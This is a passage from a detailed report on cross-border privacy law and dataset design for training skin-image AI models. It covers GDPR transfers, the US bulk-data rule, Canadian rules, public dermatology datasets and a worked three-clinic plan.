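| Digital Omnibus (Council position) | Legitimate interests for AI | Right to object; health data only if incidental | Not for a collection of clinical photographs |
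| PIPEDA | Consent | Patient understands the use; normally express | Yes |
| PIPEDA | Scholarly research | Consent impracticable; Commissioner told first | Probably not |
| Ontario's PHIPA | Research approval | Research plan, ethics board and agreement with the hospital | Only if the work is research |
| Bill C-36 (proposed) | Legitimate interest | Reasonable person would expect it; privacy impact assessment | Uncertain |
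| Bill C-36 (proposed) | Internal research | De-identified first; stays within the organisation | Yes, for photographs it already holds lawfully |

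## What changes when images or access to them cross a border?

Different rules can apply to a skin photograph when it crosses a border. The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of Europe, and letting an outside company view the data from abroad usually counts as sending it. HIPAA has no general export rule, but since 2025 a US national security rule has limited access from China and five other countries to large sets of health data, even if the data is de-identified. Canadian organisations stay responsible for data that contractors process for them abroad, and Quebec requires an assessment before export.

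### The same file in Boston and Lyon

Suppose the Boston clinic de-identifies photographs of 12,000 patients to HIPAA's standard and licenses them to a company in Lyon. HIPAA no longer protects the photographs. But the GDPR covers companies established in the EU wherever the patients live, so it would treat the photographs as health data once the Lyon company receives them if the company could realistically identify anyone. Sending them back to Boston would then be an export from Europe.

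The EDPB considers a transfer to have taken place when an organisation subject to the GDPR makes personal data available to a separate organisation outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). If an engineer at a Boston company opens a photograph on the Lyon hospital's server, the hospital has transferred it, even if nobody copies the file. A hospital doctor who opens it on her laptop at a conference in Boston is part of the hospital, so there is no transfer, but the hospital must still secure the connection.

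### Europe's transfer tools

The simplest tool is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country or sector offers an "essentially equivalent" level of protection, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. The hospital then needs no special contract for the export, but it still needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception to share health data.

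Without an adequacy decision, exporters mostly use standard contractual clauses. The Commission wrote them, and the parties cannot change their substance. There are four versions, depending on whether each party is a controller or a processor. A developer that trains its own product would sign the controller-to-controller version, which limits what the developer can do with the photographs and lets patients enforce many of the terms.

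A contract does not bind a foreign government, so the hospital must also assess whether the destination country's law and practice would let authorities demand more data than necessary, and whether extra measures could prevent this. If no measure could, the hospital cannot send the photographs.

The EDPB accepts pseudonymisation as an extra safeguard if the key stays in Europe and foreign authorities could not identify the patient from other information they hold. A close-up of a mole could meet the second condition, but a photograph of a face probably could not, because governments hold passport and visa photographs.

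A patient can also explicitly consent to a particular transfer after hearing about the risks. The EDPB interprets this exception narrowly, so it is a poor basis for regular transfers of training images.

### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

The Commission's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only organisations that join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework and publicly commit to its principles. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Members must be under the authority of the FTC or the Department of Transportation, which generally excludes non-profit hospitals and universities. The Lyon hospital could therefore use the framework to send photographs to a commercial developer in Boston, but would normally need standard clauses to send them to a non-profit hospital there.

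The EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework is still valid but under legal challenge. The Court of Justice struck down its two predecessors in 2015 and 2020 because of US surveillance practices (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected a challenge to the current framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. His appeal is pending. He argues that the US court that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is not independent, and that the safeguards on bulk collection by intelligence agencies are too weak.

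A newer problem is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which upheld President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb argues that the FTC may no longer be independent. In July 2026, the EDPB asked the Commission to review the framework, which refers explicitly to the FTC's independence. US and EU officials told a conference in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework. Duball reports that Max Schrems, whose cases brought down both earlier frameworks, was drafting another challenge. The Commission's next evaluation is due in 2027, according to Euronews (2025).

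A hospital could sign standard clauses as a fallback, but how much they would help depends on why the framework fell. The framework's limits on US surveillance also support transfers made under the clauses, so a win for Latombe would make the hospital's transfer assessment much harder. A ruling that concerned only the FTC would matter less, because the clauses do not rely on the FTC for enforcement.

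### The adequacy decision for Canada

The Commission's 2001 decision on Canada covers recipients subject to PIPEDA, and the Commission kept it in force after a review in January 2024. The Lyon hospital can therefore send photographs to a commercial developer in Toronto without standard clauses. It would need those clauses to send photographs to a Canadian public hospital, or to a university laboratory whose research falls outside PIPEDA.

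Bill C-36 would repeal the privacy rules this decision rests on, so the Commission would have to assess the new ones. The regulator's independence could be an issue in that assessment too. Morin (2026) reports in *Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude* that the Bloc Québécois supports the bill in principle but objects that the privacy commissioner would answer only to the government. Members of Parliament were beginning to study the bill on 1 December 2026.

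### Coded photographs sent without the key

If the Lyon hospital sends coded photographs to a Boston developer that cannot get the key or otherwise identify anyone, the photographs may not be personal data for the developer under *EDPS v SRB*. The Court did not address whether Europe's export rules still apply, and the judgment can be read two ways.

On one reading, if the developer receives nothing it can connect to a person, the hospital is not transferring personal data and needs neither an adequacy decision nor standard contractual clauses. The Council's proposed Article 25a on pseudonymised data would support this reading.

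Under the other reading, the export rules apply because they bind the hospital as exporter, and the photographs are personal data for the hospital because it has the key. The Court assessed the duty to inform people from the controller's perspective, and the same reasoning could apply to exports. The analogy is imperfect because the Court tied that duty to the moment of collection, and an export happens later. But the export rules also protect people from foreign authorities, which may be able to identify a patient when the developer cannot.

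The Data Privacy Framework's principles apply to key-coded research data only if the data are personal data under EU law. Whether they are is disputed, and the framework does not settle it.

The first reading is plausible for close-ups of ordinary moles, but the second is safer until a court decides, because signing standard clauses is much easier than recalling a dataset. The choice hardly matters for photographs of faces, because the developer could identify patients without the key.

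### The US bulk-data rule

A US hospital can send photographs abroad on the same HIPAA terms as to another state. It can also store identifiable images with a foreign contractor if the contractor signs a business associate agreement.

The main US restriction is a Department of Justice (DOJ) rule, 28 CFR Part 202. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and covers China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Mondaq's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule on Bulk Transfers of Sensitive Personal Data* describes it as the first US restriction on exporting personal data, and as a national security measure, not a privacy law.

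DOJ's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* also restricts "covered persons". These include companies based in the six countries, companies at least half owned by those countries or by other covered persons, the foreign employees of such companies, and foreigners who live mainly in one of the six countries. A Chinese citizen living in Boston is not a covered person unless DOJ designates them individually.

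The rule applies to health data on more than 10,000 US persons and to biometric identifiers on more than 1,000. DOJ adds up everything the same US organisation has given the same recipient over 12 months, so sending the data on the Boston clinic's 12,000 patients in three batches would not avoid the rule. De-identifying the data would not avoid it either, because the rule applies "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted".

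A photograph of rosacea is health data, but it is probably not a biometric identifier unless someone uses the face to recognise the patient. If a dataset combines several kinds of sensitive data, the lowest threshold among them applies. Precise location has a threshold of 1,000 devices, and the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) defines it as location to within 1,000 metres. A skin app with 4,000 users could therefore come under the rule if it leaves location data in users' photographs.

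DOJ prohibits selling or licensing such data to a covered person, but allows vendor, employment and investment agreements if the US organisation meets federal security requirements. "Access" includes being able to view the data, so hiring a firm in Shenzhen to label photographs on a Boston server would be a restricted transaction. De-identifying the photographs could help meet the security requirements, but the rule would still apply to them.

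Whether DOJ's rule restricts remote staff's access to data depends on who employs them. In one of DOJ's examples, a US company stores genetic data with a foreign cloud company that is not a covered person but has database managers living in a country of concern. The rule does not restrict this arrangement unless the parties set it up to evade the rule. If a US cloud company that handles its client's sensitive data hires such a manager and gives them access, the employment agreement is at least restricted.

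The Boston clinic may lawfully license the photographs to the Lyon company, but it must prohibit the company from reselling them to a covered person and must report any breach of that prohibition it learns of.

### What the rule exempts

The rule has no general exemption for research, but several narrower provisions can help:

- **Federally funded research:** The exemption covers only what the grant covers. In an example in CustomsMobile's *28 CFR 202.504* (2025), a US institution has a federal grant for genetic research and gives a covered foreign laboratory access to the data under a separate contract. That contract is not exempt.
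- **Clinical investigations:** The rule exempts data sharing that is an ordinary part of an investigation regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or of one that supports an application to the FDA for a product such as a medical device.
- **Monitoring a product in use:** Data on a product's safety or performance are exempt if they are necessary to support or keep its FDA authorisation and are de-identified or pseudonymised.
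- **Public data:** The rule does not cover data that are already lawfully available in unrestricted, open-access repositories.

A trial of a skin-cancer device could qualify for the second exemption, but collecting photographs for a model that may become a product probably would not. The FDA has objected to the exemption for clinical investigations and product monitoring, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Joins the Data Security Program Conversation*, so it may not last.

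The ban on data sales covers sales, licences and similar commercial transactions, so a free exchange between universities may also fall outside it. Because public data is treated differently, a company in Beijing can download an open skin dataset, but a US hospital cannot sell that company access to a similar dataset on a monitored server.

### Canada's export duties

Under PIPEDA, an organisation remains accountable for personal information it transfers to a contractor for processing, in Canada or abroad. If the dermatologist in Winnipeg stores photographs with a US cloud company, she must ensure comparable protection, usually by contract. The federal Privacy Commissioner also expects her to tell patients that their information may be processed in another country, where the authorities could obtain it. She does not need separate consent for the storage, but she normally would need it if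 the US company wanted to train its own product on the photographs.

Quebec is stricter. Before a Montreal company sends personal information outside the province, it must assess the information's sensitivity, the purpose, the protective measures and the law at the destination. It can send the information only if the assessment shows that it would be adequately protected, and only under a written agreement. These rules apply to transfers to Toronto as well as Boston. They also apply when someone outside Quebec uses the information on the company's behalf, so labelling photographs remotely from Toronto probably counts.

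Clause 57 of Bill C-36 would require an organisation to complete a privacy impact assessment before disclosing or transferring personal information outside Canada. It would have to reduce the risks it found, for example through contract terms or an approved certification programme, and show the regulator the assessment on request. Unlike Quebec's law, the clause would not make the transfer depend on a finding of adequate protection or cover transfers between provinces. The assessment requirement would apply to de-identified photographs but not to anonymised ones.

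### Leaving the images where they are

A developer can avoid moving the photographs in three main ways, but something still crosses the border in each case.

| Method | What crosses the border | Can the developer see the photographs? |
|---|---|---|
| Training at each site | Changes to the model's weights | No |
| Remote work in a secure processing environment | Pictures on a screen, then approved results | Usually |
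| Sharing only the finished model | The model | No |

In federated learning, the model trains at each site, so the Lyon hospital sends only weight changes to Boston. Because weight changes can reveal images, the hospital has to work out whether the changes are personal data. If they are, it still needs a transfer tool. Encryption that gives the server access only to the combined changes from many hospitals strengthens the case for anonymity.

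The hospital also needs permission to train on the photographs, even though they never leave the hospital. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data, so a developer that decides what the hospitals train, and why, could share responsibility with them.

Remote work in a secure environment makes copying harder and lets the hospital withdraw access at any time. Both help with a transfer assessment, but the assessment is still required if a Boston company's staff can see personal data. Security measures likewise do not affect whether a covered person counts as having access under DOJ's rule.

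The hospital could instead run the developer's code itself and send back only results it has checked. Or the developer could employ people in Lyon, as long as nobody at the US parent can open the photographs. The hospital would still have to consider whether US law could force the parent to obtain them. The European Health Data Space will also rely on secure environments, so European hospitals will face these questions anyway.

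If the Lyon hospital trains the model itself and shares only the finished model, it can send it to Boston without a transfer tool, provided the model is anonymous under the EDPB's test. If the model can reproduce patients' photographs, exporting it means exporting those patients' data.

DOJ's rule gives the example of a US company that trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to covered persons. The sales are prohibited because the chatbot can reproduce the data and the company knows or should know this. The same reasoning would apply to an image generator that copies its training photographs.

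Sharing only the model also makes mistakes harder to fix. If the model misses melanomas on dark skin, engineers in Boston cannot look at the missed cases to find out why. They have to rely on the hospital to describe those cases or arrange a lawful way to view them.

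## How would one training set be built from clinics in all three jurisdictions?

A developer could pool close-ups from clinics in Boston, Barcelona and Toronto, but photographs of limbs and faces should probably stay at the clinic that took them, with the model trained there. Most public collections avoid the harder problem of limbs and faces by publishing only close-ups. Their methods are a useful starting point, though a hospital in Barcelona has published some details that a Boston clinic would have to remove to meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard.

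### What existing collections did

Clinics around the world contribute images to the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive. ISIC counts about 1.2 million images in total, of which 549,571 are public. Two of its best-known collections are HAM10000 and BCN20000.

*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes 10,015 dermoscopic images gathered from a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Ethics boards at both sites approved the work. As a final check, the team reviewed every image and removed any that showed clothing, jewellery or a tattoo.

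The images in *BCN20000* (Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues, 2024) come from a hospital in Barcelona, where doctors began each patient's session by photographing a sticker with the patient's name. The team used software to read the stickers and link the pictures that followed to a diagnosis. The hospital's folders held 94,302 images, a mix of stickers, clinical photographs and dermoscopic images. Other software sorted them by type and was 98.9% accurate in a test. At that rate, it would misfile about 1,000 images, some of which could be stickers with names. Dermatologists therefore checked the results, and the team published only 18,946 dermoscopic images.

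For SCIN, Google instead recruited volunteers by showing advertisements to US adults who searched for skin problems, and 10,408 of their images went into the collection (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*). Reviewers covered faces, tattoos and landmarks. The team deleted camera metadata, masked text and excluded pictures that a reverse image search found elsewhere online. It also hid or merged details shared by fewer than ten contributors. HIPAA probably required none of this, because people uploaded the pictures themselves. But a group of ten means a 10% risk of re-identification, slightly above Ontario's 9% limit for a public release. Rao (2024), in *SCIN*, Google's announcement of the collection, concedes that nobody can guarantee perfect de-identification of images.

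| Collection | Source | Consent or approval | Faces and tattoos | Details kept | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC archive | Clinics in many countries | Varies by contributor | Varies by contributor | Often age, sex, body site and diagnosis | Set for each image |
| HAM10000 | Austria, Australia | Ethics approval | Dermoscopic images only; tattoos excluded | Age, sex, body site, diagnosis, lesion code | Non-commercial use, with credit |
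| BCN20000 | Spain | Ethics approval and informed consent | Dermoscopic images only | Five-year age band, sex, body site, diagnosis, lesion code, full date | Any use, with credit |
| SCIN | United States | Ethics approval and informed consent | Covered by reviewers | Ten-year age band, sex, race or ethnicity, skin tone, symptoms, diagnosis | Bans re-identification |

The full dates in BCN20000 would fail Safe Harbor, which allows only the year. Someone who knows the day a neighbour visited the hospital could also search for the neighbour's picture by date, age and body site.

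ISIC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that whoever uploads an image chooses its licence, and that ISIC cannot permit other uses unless the rights holder agrees. These are copyright licences, so even one that allows any use does not give a European developer a lawful basis under the GDPR.

Some ISIC collections reveal more about a patient than a single close-up would. In *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2021) gave each of 2,056 patients a code that links that patient's lesions, 16 on average. Dermatologists judge a mole partly by comparing it with the patient's others, so the code is medically useful, but it also adds a privacy risk.

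ISIC also hosts 16,954 pictures that the iToBoS project cut from whole-body images of 100 patients in Barcelona and Queensland. The project removed faces to comply with the GDPR, but neighbouring pictures overlap by 45 pixels, so software could probably join some of them and recover part of a patient's pattern of moles. Another collection contains 36 photographs of the backs of patients at a US cancer centre. Photographs of this type are hard to fit under Safe Harbor.

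### What is missing, and why

*Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 open datasets with 106,950 images. Age was available for 76.4% of the images, but ethnicity for only 1.3% and skin type for 2.1%. Of the 14 datasets that reported a country, 11 came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania. Many datasets also lacked evidence of ethical approval, according to PSL Hub's 2021 summary of the review, which has the same title.

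The situation has not improved much. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) found 35 public datasets, with more than 70% of contributors from the same three regions. Only three of the datasets included skin-tone labels.

Privacy rules are the main reason that faces are rare and locations are vague in skin-image datasets. They also affect which patients researchers include. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight German university hospitals excluded patients with tattoos close to a lesion because of privacy concerns. A model trained on images of the remaining patients would have few examples of moles beside tattoos to learn from. ISIC points out that wide photographs of the body also raise the problem of nudity.

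Privacy law is a weaker explanation for the missing skin tones. HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers to remove does not include race or skin tone. The GDPR restricts data on ethnic origin, but clinical photographs already need an Article 9 exception because they are health data. A New York cancer centre recruited 64 patients to cover all six standard skin types evenly, obtained consent, and de-identified their images under HIPAA. It then published 4,879 dermoscopic images, with several measures of skin tone, through the ISIC archive.

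Developers sometimes leave out sex and ethnicity out of caution. *Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling* (2026) describes a selfie collection that omitted both to comply with the GDPR and keep people anonymous. The researchers could have asked for explicit consent to collect them. Omitting them gives little protection, because a selfie identifies someone far more easily than their sex and ethnicity do.

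Other gaps come from which clinics and patients took part. Many of the images come from specialist melanoma centres, whose patients often have pale skin and many moles. SCIN reached a wider public, but fewer than 1.5% of its contributors had one of the three darkest tones on a ten-tone scale, because Google did not recruit by skin tone. Age, sex and ethnicity were optional, and only about half of contributors gave them.

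*Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* (2025) notes that collections of clinical photographs remain much smaller than collections of dermoscopic images. This is probably both because clinical photographs are harder to de-identify and because cancer researchers have good reasons to prefer dermoscopic images.

### Images spread through copies

Suppose a patient in BCN20000 withdraws her consent. The hospital can delete her picture from its own page and ask ISIC to do the same. But her picture may also be in ISIC's 2019 competition download, which drew on BCN20000, and in a copy of the ISIC archive hosted by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which anyone can download without an account. Copies can also have different terms. ISIC allows only non-commercial use of the competition download, while the hospital's own release allows commercial use.

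The collection has also changed. An earlier paper, *BCN20000* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019), reported 19,424 images, 478 more than the 2024 release. A developer therefore needs to record which version it used as well as the collection's name.

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, traced how widely skin images are copied between datasets. An earlier study by the team had found that 706 of the 900 training images from the 2016 ISIC competition were also in the 2017 and 2018 training sets. DermaMNIST, a popular teaching set, contains shrunken copies of the HAM10000 images. Its creators released it without file names, so the team had to ask them which image was which. If the Vienna hospital withdrew a picture, a DermaMNIST user could not find it by name.

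Software can find many copies by comparing the pictures themselves. In Fitzpatrick17k, the set of skin photographs that Knolle and colleagues used, software flagged 1,425 very similar pairs, and a reviewer confirmed that 1,402 were duplicates. Some pictures appeared up to ten times. In 93 of the flagged pairs, the two images had different diagnoses, so correcting one label could leave the other wrong.

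Even known duplicates can stay in circulation. Rotemberg and colleagues found 425 identical copies in their dataset but kept them so that it would match the version used in a competition, and published a list of the copies instead. A journal left several figures of patients' pictures out of Abhishek and colleagues' paper because of its policy on human data, but the team's own version online still includes them.

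Researchers who reuse an archive may have no reason to check for withdrawals. For *LGGC-Net* (2026), a university ethics committee waived review because it considered the ISIC images fully de-identified. A new collection could address this by giving each image a permanent random number, publishing a list of the numbers of withdrawn images, and requiring users to delete those images by a set date.

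### The three-clinic project

Suppose a company in Boston wants to train a commercial model on photographs of 12,000 patients from a private clinic in Boston, 8,000 from a public hospital in Barcelona and 5,000 from a private clinic in Toronto. Each patient has two close-ups. Half also have a photograph of a limb, and one in ten has a photograph of the face. The training set would contain 50,000 close-ups, 12,500 limb photographs and 2,500 face photographs.

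Each clinic first removes identifying details from its photographs and separates them by type, so that a face missed in one photograph does not bring the close-ups under the GDPR. It also assigns patients to training and test groups before removing any patient codes.

Next, the project has to decide which details to keep. Eight age bands, two sexes, six body areas, six skin tones and ten diagnosis groups make 5,760 combinations. With 25,000 patients, each combination would have an average of about four patients, which puts the re-identification risk at roughly 1 in 4 for each patient. If the project drops body area and keeps only four age bands, two sexes, three skin-tone groups and ten diagnosis groups, there are 240 combinations with an average of about 104 patients each. It would still have to merge the rarest combinations.

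This is the short list in the table. The long list has age in years, sex, body site, detailed skin tone, exact diagnosis, the year of the photograph and a patient code. An asterisk marks a decision on which competent lawyers could disagree.

| Photographs | Legal status | Permission | Details | Stored at | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston close-ups | De-identified under HIPAA (Safe Harbor) | None needed | Short list | Shared server | Company's approved staff |
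| Boston limbs | De-identified under HIPAA (Expert Determination)* | None needed | Long list, if the expert agrees | Clinic | Clinic staff; company's code |
| Boston faces | Protected health information | Signed authorisation | Long list | Clinic | Clinic staff; company's code |
| Barcelona close-ups | Personal data for the hospital, but probably not for the company* | Research exception* | Short list | Shared server* | Company's approved staff |
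| Barcelona limbs | Personal data | Research exception* | Long list | Hospital | Hospital staff; company's code* |
| Barcelona faces | Personal data | Explicit consent | Long list | Hospital | Hospital staff; company's code* |
| Toronto close-ups | De-identified under PHIPA | Public notice and a contract | Short list | Shared server | Company's approved staff |
| Toronto limbs | Personal health information* | Approved research plan* | Long list | Clinic | Clinic staff; company's code |
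| Toronto faces | Personal health information | Express consent | Long list | Clinic | Clinic staff; company's code |

Close-ups of palms and soles stay at the clinics with the limb photographs, because their ridges resemble fingerprints.

The shared server is in Boston, because storing the American and Canadian photographs in Barcelona could bring them under the GDPR. The Barcelona hospital signs standard contractual clauses for its close-ups, even though the clauses may not be necessary, and tells patients about the company. The Toronto close-ups cross a border, so they should also pass PIPEDA's "serious possibility" test.

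For limb photographs, the Barcelona hospital relies on Spain's 2018 data protection law. The law allows health research on pseudonymised data without consent if the researchers work separately from the people who hold the key linking the data to patients and promise not to re-identify anyone. An ethics committee must also review the project.

The US bulk-data rule covers the Boston clinic's 12,000 patients, so the company also has to check who can open their photographs.

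### One pooled set or three separate ones

The company could simplify this plan by pooling only photographs that meet the strictest rule on each point, whichever law it comes from. HIPAA's Safe Harbor is strictest on dates, the GDPR on patient codes, and Ontario's health law on telling the public about a sale.

The other simple design keeps every photograph at its clinic and trains the model at each site. The table compares the two designs, assuming that 60% of patients with face photographs agree to their use and that 3% of close-ups show palms or soles, the same share as in BCN20000's training images.

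| | One pooled set | Separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| Close-ups | 48,500 | 50,000 |
| Limb photographs | None | 12,500 |
| Faces | None | 1,500 |
| Share of all photographs | 75% | 98% |
| Details | Short list | Long list |
| Main cost | Checking the photographs | Running three systems |
| Openness | Outside researchers can inspect the photographs under licence | Outside researchers can send code to the clinics |

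The pooled set leaves out photographs that are hard to replace, including all those from which a model could learn how a rash spreads over an arm or a face. Pictures of palms and soles are only a small part of the close-ups, but just over half of the palm and sole pictures in BCN20000's training set show melanoma. Palms and soles are also a common site of melanoma in Black patients, so leaving these pictures out would widen an existing gap.

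In return, the pooled set takes little work to check and use. At ten seconds per image, a reviewer can check all 50,000 close-ups in about 140 hours. The company's engineers can then look at the model's mistakes and correct bad labels. Publishing the set for anyone to download would be much harder to justify.

Keeping the sets separate preserves more photographs and detail, but each clinic needs a secure server, enough computing power and someone to maintain it. All three clinics have to define diagnoses and skin tones the same way. A mistake in Toronto's labels is harder to find when the company's engineers can't see the pictures. But a clinic can delete a withdrawn photograph from one place before the next round of training.

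Each clinic still needs permission to use the photographs, and the company still has to check the model and its updates for leaks.

The pooled set is probably good enough for a product that only checks moles, provided that the company does not offer the product for palms and soles. A product that recognises rashes needs the wider photographs. The company could train that model on the pooled close-ups first, then send it to each clinic for further training on photographs of limbs and faces. This is the plan in the first table, and it costs more than either simple design because the company has to run both systems.

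### Where lawyers could differ

- **Barcelona close-ups:** *EDPS v SRB* supports treating them as anonymous for the company, which has no key, but does not settle whether the export rules still apply.
- **Product development as research:** If a regulator in Spain or Ontario decided that the company's work was not research, the project would need consent for the limb photographs there, and the Barcelona hospital would need another ground for its close-ups.
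- **Boston limbs:** Some lawyers would accept Safe Harbor for a plain forearm once the clinic had cropped out any tattoos, which would save the cost of an expert.
- **Toronto limbs:** A lawyer could argue that a plain forearm is already de-identified under PHIPA, since few people have a named picture to compare with it. Without an official method for testing this, the plan treats them all as identifiable.
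- **Training in Barcelona:** Lawyers could disagree on whether the company is a joint controller of photographs that its staff never see. The company and the hospital should divide their duties in writing before training starts.
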